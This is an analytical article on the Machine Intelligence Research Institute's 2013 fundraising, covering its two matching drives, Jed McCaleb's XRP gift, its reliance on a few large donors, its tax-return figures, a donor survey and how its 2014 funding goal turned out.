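# MIRI's review of its 2013 fundraising, donors and revenue

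## The institute and its two fundraising drives of 2013

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than humans. On 2 April 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, published *2013 in Review: Fundraising*, a blog post in which he listed the gifts MIRI received in 2013 by source, compared them with earlier years and set a goal of $1.7 million for 2014. It was the fifth of six posts reviewing the year. The first covered operations and laid out the plan for the series, and the next three covered outreach, strategic and expository research, and Friendly AI research. The sixth came out in June 2014 as *Our mid-2014 strategic plan*. Muehlhauser described the series as personal and mostly qualitative, because MIRI had not yet found measurements that tracked what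 it cared about.

Muehlhauser used "2013" to mean March 2013 to the end of February 2014. MIRI usually held one drive in summer and another in December and January, and some gifts from the winter drive did not arrive until February, so using calendar years would have split that drive across two years.

### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded the organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and worked there alone until 2004. By 2006 it was putting most of its effort into outreach, above all the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI that also earned money from ticket sales. It also ran training in rationality (the skills of sound reasoning and decision-making).

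The institute gave up both within a few months. In mid-2012 it began negotiating with Singularity University, a separate organisation that had offered to buy the Summit, and the sale closed that December. The institute agreed to change its name to keep the two "Singularity" brands apart, and announced the new one on 30 January 2013 in *We are now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which had developed within the institute during 2012 and had fully separate finances by 2013, took over the training.

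Muehlhauser told supporters in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* that it was "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He added that most of the money from the sale would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" rather than daily operations. So the sale ended the ticket income and the cost of staging the event, but added little to the running budget. Some donors who had valued the rationality work also moved their gifts to CFAR, as MIRI had planned.

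Muehlhauser used "Friendly AI research" to mean technical work on making smarter-than-human AI safe and beneficial. *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, published that April, explains why MIRI chose to concentrate on the mathematical side of this work. More outreach seemed to have doubtful value, and institutes at Oxford and Cambridge could do it with a prestige that MIRI could not match. Research on AI strategy was valuable but hard to buy, since very few people knew enough to contribute. By contrast, a precisely stated mathematical problem could interest a mathematician who did not care about MIRI's mission. The standard example was the Löbian obstacle, a problem from mathematical logic about how far a program can trust the proofs of a rewritten version of itself.

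The plan was also cheap at first, since MIRI expected most of its 2013 research workshops to cost about $5,000 each. It preferred to test ideas in workshops before hiring anyone, partly because it was short of money for salaries, so much of what donors paid for that year was an attempt to find out whom to hire. At the end of 2013 it had five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher.

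### The summer drive

Both drives of 2013 were matching challenges, in which a backer promises to match other people's donations at a set rate, up to a cap and until a deadline. The institute had run such challenges for years. In the winter of 2010–11, Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and software executive Edwin Evans backed the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, and the Singularity Institute's summer 2012 drive had a goal of $150,000.

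The winter 2012 drive, the last before the change of strategy took effect, was smaller. MIRI reported in *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013) that donors gave $115,000 and backers matched it, for a total of $230,000. The December newsletter had given 5 January as the deadline, but the drive ran until 20 January.

MIRI aimed to raise much more in its summer 2013 drive. Tallinn, Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall and Alexei Andreev together put up $200,000, and MIRI promised in its summer announcement (2013) to match every donation dollar for dollar until 15 August. It planned to spend the money on more workshops, write-ups of open problems, ebooks and the groundwork for a research team. MIRI announced the offer on its blog on 8 July and waited about two weeks before posting it to Less Wrong, the discussion site that it maintained. Muehlhauser explained in the thread there that he had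 waited partly to learn which channels donors followed. Donors in the thread reported gifts ranging from $10, given by a student, to $5,000.

At 8:45 p.m. on the last day of the drive, MIRI announced on Facebook that it was $555 short of its goal, and eight minutes later Benjamin Hoffman gave exactly that amount. His gift brought the total to $400,000 and made the drive the largest fundraiser in the institute's history, according to *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013). The total was about 74 percent higher than the previous winter's. A single gift from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb in the same fundraising year was worth more than the whole drive raised.

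### The winter drive

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an existing donor to the institute, was the only backer of the winter drive, offering up to $250,000 in matching funds. He would match most donations at the usual rate of one dollar for each dollar given, but would add three dollars for each dollar from "new large donors". MIRI's winter announcement defined a new large donor as someone who had previously given the institute less than $5,000 in total and who gave or pledged $5,000 or more. Someone who had given $100 every year since 2006 could therefore qualify by giving or pledging $5,000.

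MIRI made the threshold easier to reach in several ways. It counted six months of pledged monthly gifts in full, so $834 a month was enough. Employer matching also counted, so a donor whose employer matched gifts could qualify with $2,500 of their own. Bitcoin and XRP, the cryptocurrency of the Ripple network, counted at their market value on the day, and MIRI pointed out that both had recently risen sharply. The deadline was 15 January 2014. MIRI expected to need many gifts at the 3:1 rate to use up Thiel's $250,000.

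The winter drive used up its matching funds three weeks early. Patrick LaVictoire, lead author of one of MIRI's 2013 research papers, made the closing donation. In *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* Muehlhauser wrote that he had not expected the drive to finish so quickly. He credited the 3:1 matching offer, which had brought in ten new large donors, "an uncommonly high number". He asked anyone still deciding between MIRI and CFAR to give to CFAR.

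The 3:1 rate also emptied the fund faster. Thiel gave $15,000 for a new large donor's minimum gift of $5,000, so ten such gifts would use $150,000 of the $250,000 cap and leave $100,000 to match everyone else's gifts at 1:1. Let N be the money from new large donors and R the money from the rest. The cap runs out when 3N + R = $250,000. The total raised at that point is N + R + $250,000, or $500,000 − 2N. Each extra dollar from a new large donor therefore lowers the total at which the drive ends by two dollars.

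With ten new large donors, N was at least $50,000. If all ten received the 3:1 match in full, other people's gifts totaled at most $150,000 when the cap was reached, and the whole drive totaled at most $400,000. The winter 2013 figures in the table are calculated from the published terms; MIRI reported the others.

| Drive | Backers' money | Everyone else's gifts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2012 | $115,000 | $115,000 | $230,000 |
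| Summer 2013 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Winter 2013 | $250,000 | at most $150,000 | at most $400,000 |

On these figures, the winter drive finished early and required less money from ordinary donors than the summer drive. If Thiel had matched every gift one for one, his money would have lasted until other donors had given $250,000. MIRI doubted that they would give that much, and if it was right, the 3:1 offer cost it little. Otherwise, MIRI gave up $100,000 or more in other people's gifts in exchange for ten larger donors who might give again.

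### Whether matching brings in new money

In December 2011, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in GiveWell's *Why you shouldn't let "donation matching" affect your giving* that a match adds nothing if the backer would have given the money anyway. He called a match illusory when a charity presents a large gift of this kind as conditional. He allowed that some matches are real, since a project may need a fixed sum before it can start, or a backer may truly hold money back to sway other people. But he guessed that illusory matching was the norm.

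MIRI did not say in either announcement what would happen to unclaimed matching money. Tallinn had backed an earlier match and Thiel was an established donor, and people who give repeatedly to a cause would probably have given something in 2013 without a challenge. But Guy Srinivasan, who had put up part of the match for the institute's summer 2011 drive, commented under Karnofsky's post that he would spend any unclaimed part of his share on partying, so the institute would get that money only if others gave. Karnofsky replied that this sounded to him like extortion. MIRI reported no such promise from the 2013 backers, and both drives reached their caps, so there was no unclaimed money to show what they would have done with it.

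*Matching-donation fundraisers can be harmfully dishonest*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a real match invites double counting. Applied to the winter drive, this means that each of the ten new large donors could believe that a $5,000 gift had caused $20,000 to reach MIRI, or $200,000 in total, while Thiel could believe that his offer had caused the same $200,000. Together they would claim $400,000 of credit for $200,000 in donations. The error does little harm if donors would otherwise have spent the money on holidays, but it can do real harm if they would have given it to another charity that they rated more highly, and MIRI and CFAR were drawing on many of the same people. The essay grew out of a question from CFAR's executive director, Anna Salamon. It prefers the approach MIRI took in its summer 2015 fundraiser, when it dropped matching and told donors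 what it would do at each of several levels of funding.

Economists describe a match by the price of giving, which is what a donor pays for the charity to receive one dollar. If the backer adds m dollars per dollar, the price is 1/(1 + m), or 50 cents under Thiel's ordinary terms and 25 cents for new large donors. *Matching Subsidies and Voluntary Contributions* (Epperson and Reif, 2019) reviews the experiments and reports that in most field trials a match raised what donors themselves gave, though several trials found no clear effect. In the best-known trial, Dean Karlan and John List wrote to a non-profit's past contributors and offered some of them matches of one, two or three dollars per dollar. The offers raised giving by 19 percent on average, not counting the match. The higher ratios did no better than the lower ones, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's summary.

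That last result may not apply to Thiel's 3:1 offer, because Karlan and List applied a single ratio to gifts of any size, while Thiel's offer had a threshold. Under his terms, someone with no record of giving who sent $4,999 drew $4,999 in matching funds, and someone who sent $5,000 drew $15,000, so the final dollar was worth about $10,000 to MIRI. That jump could well persuade people to give $5,000 even if the ratio alone has no effect. The experiments are little help in judging this. *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025) pooled 26 papers and found that giving responds strongly to matching, with some sign of publication bias, but it left out schemes with thresholds. A field experiment by Helms-McCarty, Diette and Holloway (2016) is closer in purpose. It found that promising a $10 bonus on each donation helped to recruit new donors, but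 that bonus was far smaller than the $15,000 available under Thiel's offer.

Carl Shulman, whom MIRI had described that April as one of its staff researchers, defended the design while the drive was still running. He did so in a comment of 4 December 2013 on GiveWell's *Good Ventures matching gift to GiveDirectly and grants to top charities*, a post about another charity's match. He argued that if a match is meant to find new donors, matching money spent on committed donors is wasted, and a higher rate for newcomers pays for recruitment more directly. This is a good answer to part of Karnofsky's complaint, since a backer who was always going to give $250,000 can still choose terms that bring in people who would not otherwise have given. Shulman also thought the details needed testing and could go wrong, since people who came to expect such offers might hold back small gifts until they could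 make one large enough to qualify.

Donors can also give earlier than they had planned. One donor wrote during the drive that, because of the 3:1 offer, he had given $5,000 at once by drawing on what he expected to give MIRI in the future. He counts as a new large donor, although some of that money would otherwise have come later.

The ten new large donors are suggestive evidence that the offer worked, and Muehlhauser, who knew the usual numbers, was surprised to see so many. But MIRI made the offer to everyone at once, so there was no comparison group. Bitcoin and XRP had also risen sharply, which made some supporters richer, and MIRI had a year of new research to show. Some of the ten may have planned to give $3,000 and given more because of the offer. A firmer test would be whether they gave again in later years without a 3:1 match, but the retention chart in Muehlhauser's review can't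 show this because it groups all returning donors together.

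## Where the 2013 money came from and how much depended on three donors

The two drives together raised at most $800,000. In its review, MIRI counted all gifts from the March-to-February fundraising year, which totaled about twice that. Muehlhauser's figures are approximate and cover only donations and grants. He left out other revenue, such as ebook sales, because he did not expect it to contribute much to MIRI's future funding.

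He listed the income by source but gave no total or percentages, so those in this table are calculated from his figures.

| Source | Amount | Share of total (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb, in XRP | $525,000 | 32% |
| Peter Thiel | $250,000 | 15% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $100,000 | 6% |
| Other individuals, plus corporate matching | $690,000 | 42% |
| Investling, in kind | $89,000 | 5% |
| Give for Free | $5,000 | less than 1% |
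| Grants | $0 | 0% |
| **Total (calculated)** | **$1,659,000** | **100%** |

Investling's donation was in-kind, meaning goods or services, but Muehlhauser did not say what it supplied. "Give for Free" covered ways of raising money at no cost to the supporter, mainly a MIRI affinity card, a payment card that passes part of its income to a charity. The zero for grants excludes Google Grants, Google's free advertising for non-profits. MIRI had only begun applying for other grants in late 2013, and several applications were still pending.

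### How much three donors supplied

McCaleb, Thiel and Tallinn together gave $875,000, or about 53 percent of the total. Excluding in-kind gifts, which MIRI could not spend, their share was about 56 percent. McCaleb alone gave about 32 percent of the total.

The top-three share understates how much MIRI relied on a few people, because the $690,000 from "other individuals" also included some large gifts. Tallinn gave $100,000 in the whole fundraising year, so the other three backers of the $200,000 summer match, Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall and Alexei Andreev, must have given at least $100,000 between them. Six people thus supplied at least 59 percent of the total. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists five of the six (Thiel through his foundation) among contributors who have each given at least $500,000 since 2000.

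MIRI could nearly have covered its 2013 spending without its three largest donors. Smaller donors and Give for Free brought in $695,000. MIRI spent $702,093 in calendar 2013, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which lists figures from MIRI's Form 990, the annual return that US charities file with the tax authority. The two periods differ by two months, but the sums are close enough to suggest that the three large donors mostly funded growth and savings.

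That comparison has two weaknesses. First, some of the smaller gifts might not have come without the matching offers that Thiel and Tallinn backed, and the $250,000 listed for Thiel equals the cap on his winter match, so if he really would have kept unclaimed money, MIRI needed other people's gifts to get his. Second, MIRI's spending was unusually low that year, and it could not have expanded on $695,000 a year.

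Thiel, Tallinn and the other individuals gave a total of $1,040,000, counting corporate matching. The two matching drives account for at most $800,000 of that, so at least $240,000 came in outside the drives, not counting McCaleb's gift.

### McCaleb's gift of XRP

McCaleb had founded the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox before he created Ripple, an online payments network whose users need XRP to pay for transactions.

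MIRI's largest gift of the year came about after Muehlhauser decided in late 2013 that MIRI should accept XRP as well as bitcoin, and contacted McCaleb for advice. McCaleb replied that he had been thinking of giving MIRI some XRP himself. Muehlhauser had not known that McCaleb was a fan of MIRI's research. Jon Southurst reported the exchange in CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* on 19 January 2014.

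Muehlhauser valued the gift at $525,000, the market value of the XRP when McCaleb gave it. At that value, it was the largest single donation in the institute's history. Muehlhauser acknowledged that XRP was volatile and that it was hard to find a valuation that was both more accurate and principled. The price rose sharply soon after the donation, and on 27 March 2014 it was still higher than on the day of the gift.

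MIRI now had much of its money in one young cryptocurrency. In *Want to help MIRI by investing in XRP?*, a January 2014 blog post, MIRI said it held more XRP than made sense in a diversified portfolio and offered to sell some to its supporters. It also hoped to bring more people onto the Ripple network. Supporters who bought at the market price were taking on some of MIRI's risk rather than making a donation. Muehlhauser told CoinDesk that MIRI was also converting some of the XRP into dollars and bitcoin and keeping "a significant chunk" as an investment. Bitcoin was volatile too, so only the money converted into dollars was free of cryptocurrency risk.

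By 27 March MIRI had sold about 25 percent of its XRP for about $227,000. At the same average price, the whole holding would have brought in about $908,000, 73 percent more than Muehlhauser's valuation. MIRI could not count on that, since the price might fall and a large sale could push it down. Muehlhauser concluded only that it was "quite plausible" that MIRI would eventually get $525,000 or more. The arithmetic supports him, because MIRI needed another $298,000 from the remaining three-quarters, which had been worth about $394,000 on the day of the gift. MIRI would reach $525,000 if it sold the rest at an average of about 76 percent of the donation-day price.

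The top-three share also depends on how McCaleb's gift is valued. It rises to about 62 percent if the gift counts as $908,000 and falls to about 42 percent if it counts only as the $227,000 that MIRI had received by late March. Muehlhauser's $525,000 is a reasonable middle figure and follows the usual practice of valuing a gift on the day it arrives.

Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page of data from MIRI's 2014 return, gives some signs of what happened to the rest of the XRP. MIRI held $512,105 in "other securities" at the end of 2013 and only $13,996 a year later, and it made a net loss of $129,329 on the securities it sold during 2014. MIRI did not label any of these as XRP, but $512,105 is close to the value of McCaleb's gift, so MIRI may have sold most of the remaining coins in 2014 for less than their book value.

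In January 2014 MIRI expected that the XRP gift and the winter drive would together let it hire the beginnings of a full-time Friendly AI research team that year. In MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), Muehlhauser wrote that the XRP donation had let the research program move ahead faster than he had planned.

### Whether funding grew by 75 percent

Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI's funding grew by about 75 percent from 2012 to 2013. He gave no dollar figure for 2012 in the text, and his chart of yearly totals leaves out in-kind donations. If the 75 percent also leaves them out, the 2013 figure was $1,570,000 and the 2012 figure was roughly $897,000.

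On those numbers, income rose by about $673,000, and McCaleb's gift made up 78 percent of the rise. Without it, growth would have been about 16 percent. "About 75 percent" could mean anything from 70 to 80 percent, so growth without his gift could have been between 13 and 20 percent.

Leaving out McCaleb is a harsh test, because it removes the largest donor from 2013 and nobody from 2012. Charities of MIRI's size often depend on a few large gifts, and finding a new large donor is a fundraising success. But MIRI later called the gift a "one-time, outlier donation" and excluded it when comparing 2013 with 2014. The 16 percent figure is the better guide to whether MIRI's ordinary support was growing.

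Muehlhauser himself thought the comparison with 2012 was problematic, because MIRI had become such a different organisation. He gave three reasons, and they do not all point the same way:

- Some supporters had bought tickets to the Singularity Summit when they might otherwise have donated, or had donated less because they bought one. Donations in 2012 therefore understated what supporters were paying, which makes the growth look larger.
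- In 2012 the institute could not easily separate CFAR's donations and expenses from its own. This inflated the 2012 figure and makes the growth look smaller.
- Some donors moved their gifts to CFAR in 2013. This also makes the growth look smaller.

Muehlhauser did not estimate the size of any of these effects, so they cannot correct the 75 percent in either direction.

He also revised the post on 16 April 2014, two weeks after publishing it. After a donor asked for a change to the chart of total donations per year, he replaced it with one that divided each year's donations between new and returning donors. He updated the post to match small corrections MIRI had since made to its donor database, so the current figures may differ slightly from those he published on 2 April.

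### What the tax returns add

MIRI's tax returns offer a check on the growth figure, though an imperfect one. They cover calendar years, which split the winter drives, and Muehlhauser warned that his numbers would not match them. These are the main figures from ProPublica, with the changes calculated:

| | 2012 | 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $1,006,055 | $1,329,419 | +32% |
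| Program services | $295,086 | $1,203 | almost −100% |
| Sales of assets | $332,324 | $365,806 | +10% |
| Total revenue | $1,633,946 | $1,722,383 | +5% |
| Expenses | $1,314,099 | $702,093 | −47% |
| Net assets at year-end | $752,290 | $1,778,189 | +136% |

Contributions rose by 32 percent, less than half the growth that Muehlhauser reported. Program service revenue, the money a charity earns from its activities, fell almost to zero after the institute sold the Summit. If that income was mostly ticket sales, it gives some idea of the first problem on Muehlhauser's list. Contributions and program service revenue together rose by about 2 percent.

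The 32 percent growth figure may be too low, however. According to Civic Intelligence, MIRI listed its 2013 gifts in its 2014 return as $1,329,419, the figure in the table, but also as $1,617,844 in a schedule that tests how much of a charity's support comes from the public. The same schedule put 2012 gifts at $1,057,440, which would make the growth 53 percent. MIRI did not explain the difference in the return.

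The higher figure fits better with Muehlhauser's $1,570,000. It also fits the statement in MIRI's review of 2014 that giving grew slightly from 2013 to 2014, excluding McCaleb's gifts in both years. That growth is about 4 percent with the higher figure and about 41 percent with the lower one. But in the same review, Muehlhauser described the 2014 total of $1,237,557 as "slightly less" than the 2013 total, which fits the lower figure better.

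Without McCaleb's gift, MIRI's contributions grew by far less than 75 percent on every measure. If both calendar-year figures include his gift at $525,000, other contributions rose by about 3 percent from 2012 to 2013 on the higher figure and fell by about 20 percent on the lower one. They rose by 16 percent on Muehlhauser's fundraising year, which is probably the fairer measure because it counts each winter drive within a single year.

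This comparison assumes MIRI recorded the XRP in 2013, which it probably did. MIRI included the gift in its 2013 total when it switched to reviewing calendar years. The only non-cash gift in its 2014 return was worth $104,822, far too little to be the XRP donation.

It is less clear what MIRI sold to produce the $365,806 from asset sales. That line records the gain or loss after subtracting what the assets had cost, as the figures behind the 2014 loss show. XRP can explain at most part of it, since MIRI had received only about $227,000 from selling XRP by late March 2014, before subtracting any cost. Payments for the Summit or gains on bitcoin are possible explanations, but the return data do not identify the assets. MIRI's accountant also prepared a review report for 2013, where a breakdown would normally appear.

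The returns give clearer figures for MIRI's reserves. Its net assets at the end of 2012 would have covered about seven months of expenses at that year's rate. A year later, they would have covered about two and a half years at the 2013 rate. Much of that improvement came from spending less after giving up the Summit and CFAR. At the 2012 rate, the end-of-2013 reserves would have lasted about 16 months.

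McCaleb's $525,000 gift was an important part of MIRI's reserves, but without it the net assets would still have covered about 1.8 years of spending at the 2013 rate. The year-end figure for net assets may be too low, because until 2014 MIRI used cash accounting, which generally records money only when it comes in or goes out. When MIRI switched to accrual accounting, which records income when the organisation earns it and costs when it incurs them, it reported an adjustment of $663,840 to be spread over four years, and the first part raised its net assets.

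MIRI did not plan to keep spending at the 2013 rate, though. If its yearly spending had risen to the $1.7 million Muehlhauser hoped to raise in 2014, the reserves would have lasted about one year.

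## What MIRI learned about its donors and how its 2014 plan turned out

Three donors gave about half of the money MIRI raised in 2013, but dozens of others each gave thousands of dollars. To learn how it had attracted these donors, MIRI asked nearly everyone who gave more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it, why they gave that year and how they preferred to stay in contact. About 35 people answered.

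### The donor survey

About seven in ten of the 35 donors had found MIRI through Yudkowsky's writing. Twenty-one came through his posts on Less Wrong or on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he wrote before Less Wrong opened. Four more came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan-fiction novel in which he tries to teach readers to reason better. The remaining ten or so named other sources.

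Nearly all of them gave partly because they thought MIRI's mission was highly important, and about half also mentioned the new focus on technical research and its results. That was good news for MIRI, which had recently given up its conference and its rationality training. But some supporters may have disliked the change and stopped giving, and MIRI would not have asked them.

Four is a low number for the novel, given that Muehlhauser's post on outreach a few months earlier had called it the most common first contact among people he saw doing something useful for MIRI for the first time. Yudkowsky's blog essays came second. The two findings need not conflict, because Muehlhauser had been asking newcomers, including researchers, while the survey went to people who could spare more than $3,000, many of whom may have followed Yudkowsky's blog for years. Muehlhauser had also warned that MIRI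 was still collecting data that might change his conclusions.

An anonymous donor gives a fuller account in MIRI's *Donor Story #1*. This donor came through Less Wrong and looked into MIRI mostly to check a decision already made. One of the strongest pushes toward giving came from a critique of MIRI by Karnofsky, of GiveWell. In it, Karnofsky suggested, among other things, that developers could build AI as a tool that advises people rather than as an agent that acts by itself. The donor thought this plainly wrong, then found that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had rejected it for similar reasons. The donor concluded that few people understood the problem and that MIRI was one of the few places that did.

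The donor recognised that someone who learns about a subject from Yudkowsky should expect a bias towards his view of it, and spent four months trying to correct for that before feeling confident enough to give. The summer matching drive then set a deadline, which probably affected when the donor gave but not whether they gave. MIRI later said in *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) that most large donors were happy to give whether or not it raised matching funds, which is close to what Karnofsky had suspected of matching drives in general.

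The survey is weak evidence about where to find new donors. MIRI asked only people who had given, so it could not compare them with people who read the same blogs and gave nothing, or who heard of MIRI elsewhere and turned it down. If most people who knew of MIRI in 2013 knew of it through Less Wrong, most of its donors would have come from there even if Less Wrong readers were no more generous than anyone else. MIRI also left out everyone who gave $3,000 or less, and it did not publish how many people it had asked, so the response rate can't be calculated. Because the survey counted people rather than dollars, McCaleb would be only one of 35 even though he gave 175 times the survey's minimum, and the results are little help in predicting where the next gift of that size might come from.

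MIRI had little better evidence to rely on. Muehlhauser had wanted to run frequent experiments in 2013, including some on fundraising, but improving how MIRI was run had taken up the time. He also met few donors in his ordinary work. In MIRI's *2014 winter matching challenge* (2014), he told donors this and invited them to arrange a call.

### Where MIRI decided to look for donors

Muehlhauser reported that MIRI still found it very difficult to win donors who had not already spent a long time with ideas such as effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time), applied rationality, and the risks of human extinction and of advanced AI. MIRI would therefore look for new donors in communities that already discussed these ideas. It would usually direct newcomers to those communities first rather than press them for money straight away.

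Muehlhauser's better evidence for this came from MIRI's talks. In 2013, by his recollection, its staff spoke about controlling superintelligent AI to roughly 145 people at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook and two smaller technology companies. He knew of no specific benefit from these talks, apart from keeping in touch with existing supporters. Talks to about 50 people at the Effective Altruism Summit did bring in donations. He blamed "inferential distance", the number of steps of argument between what listeners already believe and what the speaker wants them to accept. The comparison is small and informal, but unlike the survey it includes people who heard the case and did not donate.

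The policy made sense for an organisation with five full-time staff, because an hour with someone already worried about AI was likely to raise more than an hour with someone who needed the whole argument explained. Fundraising was also cheap. MIRI's return for 2014 lists fundraising costs of $48,521, according to Civic Intelligence, or about 4 cents per dollar of contributions.

The drawback was that MIRI depended on a small social world. Many of its members read the same writers and gave to the same few charities, so MIRI could lose many donors at once over a quarrel or to a more attractive charity. People who had learned about AI from Yudkowsky were also less likely than outsiders to notice if his institute's research was going wrong. And later donor surveys would tend to confirm the policy, because a charity that asks for money mainly inside one circle will find that its donors come from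 that circle.

Sending newcomers to Less Wrong and to effective altruist groups might bring MIRI more donors, but that would take years and depend partly on other organisations. The gain in efficiency was probably worth the risk for a single year's budget, but it did not protect MIRI against losing a major donor such as Thiel or McCaleb. MIRI needed money from institutions for that.

### The $1.7 million goal

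By June 2014, MIRI expected little money that year from its pending grant applications. It treated them mainly as a way to learn how to win large grants later, which would diversify its funding. It also expected little from corporate sponsors, because its work had little near-term commercial use and advisers had warned that sponsors often wanted more than their money was worth. In its summer appeal, MIRI (2014) said it was also looking into federal funding, such as from the National Science Foundation. MIRI received its first large research grant in 2015, too late to meet the goal.

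So individuals would have to supply nearly all of the $1.7 million that Muehlhauser hoped to raise between March 2014 and the end of February 2015. He called this a "stretch" goal with a substantial chance of failure and promised to spend more of his time on fundraising.

His argument for it was that MIRI could now put far more money to good use than a year earlier. It had three full-time Friendly AI researchers, with Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares joining Yudkowsky that April, and was considering hiring several others if it could afford them. It could also run more workshops, since about 25 past participants had performed well and wanted to return, and about 40 applicants looked promising. MIRI had also written up several more of its open problems so that outside researchers could work on them.

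To meet the goal, MIRI needed to raise ordinary giving by 63 percent unless another very large donor turned up. The 2013 total of about $1,659,000 was only slightly below the goal, but it included McCaleb's $525,000 and Investling's in-kind donation. Without those, 2013 giving came to about $1,045,000. MIRI had no record of raising as much ordinary giving as it now needed. According to its *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016), its grants and contributions averaged about $1 million a year over the five years before 2015.

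### What MIRI raised in 2014

MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014, about 73 percent of the goal. The comparison is inexact because the result covers the calendar year and MIRI had switched to accrual accounting. But Muehlhauser wrote that fundraising "fell far short", and a two-month difference at either end is unlikely to explain a $462,000 gap. Excluding a second gift from McCaleb, the 2014 total was about $1,133,000, roughly 8 percent above the $1,045,000 for the previous fundraising year.

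In the table below, the shares and the last amount before the total are calculated from the figures in the review.

| Source | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Summer matching drive | about $400,000 | 32% |
| Winter matching drive | about $200,000 | 16% |
| SV Gives, a one-day charity drive | about $175,000 | 14% |
| Thiel Foundation, outside the match | about $150,000 | 12% |
| Jed McCaleb, in XRP | about $105,000 | 8% |
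| Everything else | about $208,000 | 17% |
| **Total** | **$1,237,557** | **100%** |

Tallinn, Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall put up $200,000 for the summer match, and 116 donors took part. McCaleb launched a new cryptocurrency, Stellar, during the drive. MIRI accepted more than 850,000 donated stellars from over 3,000 accounts but did not count them towards the match, according to MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014).

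In the winter Thiel pledged $250,000, the same sum as the year before, but on different terms. He gave $150,000 unconditionally and offered only $100,000 to match donations dollar for dollar, with no higher rate for new large donors. Eighty-three donors gave enough to claim the full match. MIRI said it needed less from this drive because it had raised substantially more before December than in 2013.

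Thiel, McCaleb and the three summer backers together gave at least $555,000, or 45 percent of the year's contributions. MIRI did not say how the summer backers divided their $200,000, so the top three donors' share could be between 34 and 45 percent, assuming the summer backers gave nothing outside the match. Even 45 percent is well below the top three's 53 percent share in 2013, mainly because McCaleb gave much less.

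### SV Gives

On 6 May 2014, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ran SV Gives, a 24-hour fundraiser for local charities. More than 14,000 donors gave $7.9 million to 650 charities, with a minimum gift of $10, according to Palo Alto Online's *SV Gives fundraiser nets nearly 8 million* (2014). MIRI (2014) had told its supporters beforehand that philanthropists had put up over $250,000 in matching funds and prizes. One prize paid $2,000 every hour to the charity with the most individual donors in that hour.

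A charity with well-organised supporters can win a prize like that with very little money. In a post on Less Wrong, MIRI asked readers to give $10 every hour they were awake. It most wanted gifts between 1 a.m. and 7 a.m. Pacific Time, when many of its overseas supporters would be awake but other charities' donors would be asleep. MIRI raised about $112,000 from supporters that day, plus $63,000 in prizes and matching funds from people who would not normally have given to it. The supporters' gifts alone were about nine times the average for the 650 charities.

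This is the best evidence that a close community was worth cultivating, since few charities could have persuaded people to set an alarm to give $10. But it also distorted MIRI's count of donors. Muehlhauser reported strong growth in new donors in 2014, most of it from small gifts during SV Gives. Much of the growth in returning donors came from lapsed donors who gave a little that day. One supporter wrote on Less Wrong that they had got their father to give $10 to help MIRI win the prize for the most donors over the whole day. A parent who gives as a favour is unlikely to give again in future years. The number of new donors fell in 2015, according to MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016).

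### Recruiting before fundraising

Muehlhauser attributed the shortfall to MIRI's decision, shortly after setting the goal, to concentrate on recruiting researchers instead of raising money. He still thought this was right. MIRI's June 2014 plan, which came more than two months after it set the goal, only partly fits this account. The plan ranked recruiting above fundraising but still listed "Fundraise heavily" third. MIRI also repeated the $1.7 million goal and was looking for a full-time director of development.

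MIRI's recruiting had mixed results. Fallenstein and Soares had already joined by June, but the next full-time researcher, LaVictoire, did not join until March 2015. Muehlhauser judged that the research program had grown less than he intended, mostly because MIRI had too few staff to start new recruiting efforts. MIRI did launch MIRIx, which supported independent groups studying its research problems, and about 85 people had attended at least one MIRIx workshop by the time of the review. MIRI held only one research workshop of its own in 2014, although its capacity to run more had been one reason for the goal.

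The accounts support Muehlhauser's verdict better than the hiring record does. MIRI spent $947,787 in 2014, about $290,000 less than it received in contributions. Missing the goal did not force it to cut anything. Had MIRI raised another $462,000, it would probably have saved much of the money, because it had a greater shortage of people than of funds.

### Were the gift sizes typical?

In the review of 2014, Muehlhauser wrote little about dependence on large donors beyond setting McCaleb's 2013 gift aside as a one-time outlier. McCaleb also gave in 2014, but never again as much as in 2013. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists his total as $773,137 as of April 2026, including any matching funds his gifts attracted.

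The review also has a chart that divides each year's money among small, mid-sized, large and very large donors. Muehlhauser wrote that, in his understanding, the spread in 2012, 2013 and 2014 was "fairly typical of non-profits our size". He gave no evidence for this, such as figures from comparable charities. He may well have been right, but "typical" is an odd description of a year in which one person gave about a third of the money, especially since he called that person's gift an outlier.

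A chart of this kind could not settle the matter anyway, because it shows how much money came from each size of donor but not how many people gave it. $500,000 from one person is much easier to lose than $100,000 from each of five. MIRI's review of 2015 adds only that large donors, the group below "very large", gave 26 percent of contributions in 2014 and 31 percent in 2015. A proper test would compare the share from MIRI's few biggest donors with the same share at other non-profits with incomes of $1 million to $2 million. If the shares matched, MIRI's dependence would be normal for its size, but it would still be just as risky.

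Muehlhauser covered 2014 in a single post. He wrote that the five-part review of 2013 had taken more effort than it was worth, and that 2013 had been an unusually complicated year. The shorter review did not include a donor survey, and he no longer gave a separate figure for Tallinn.

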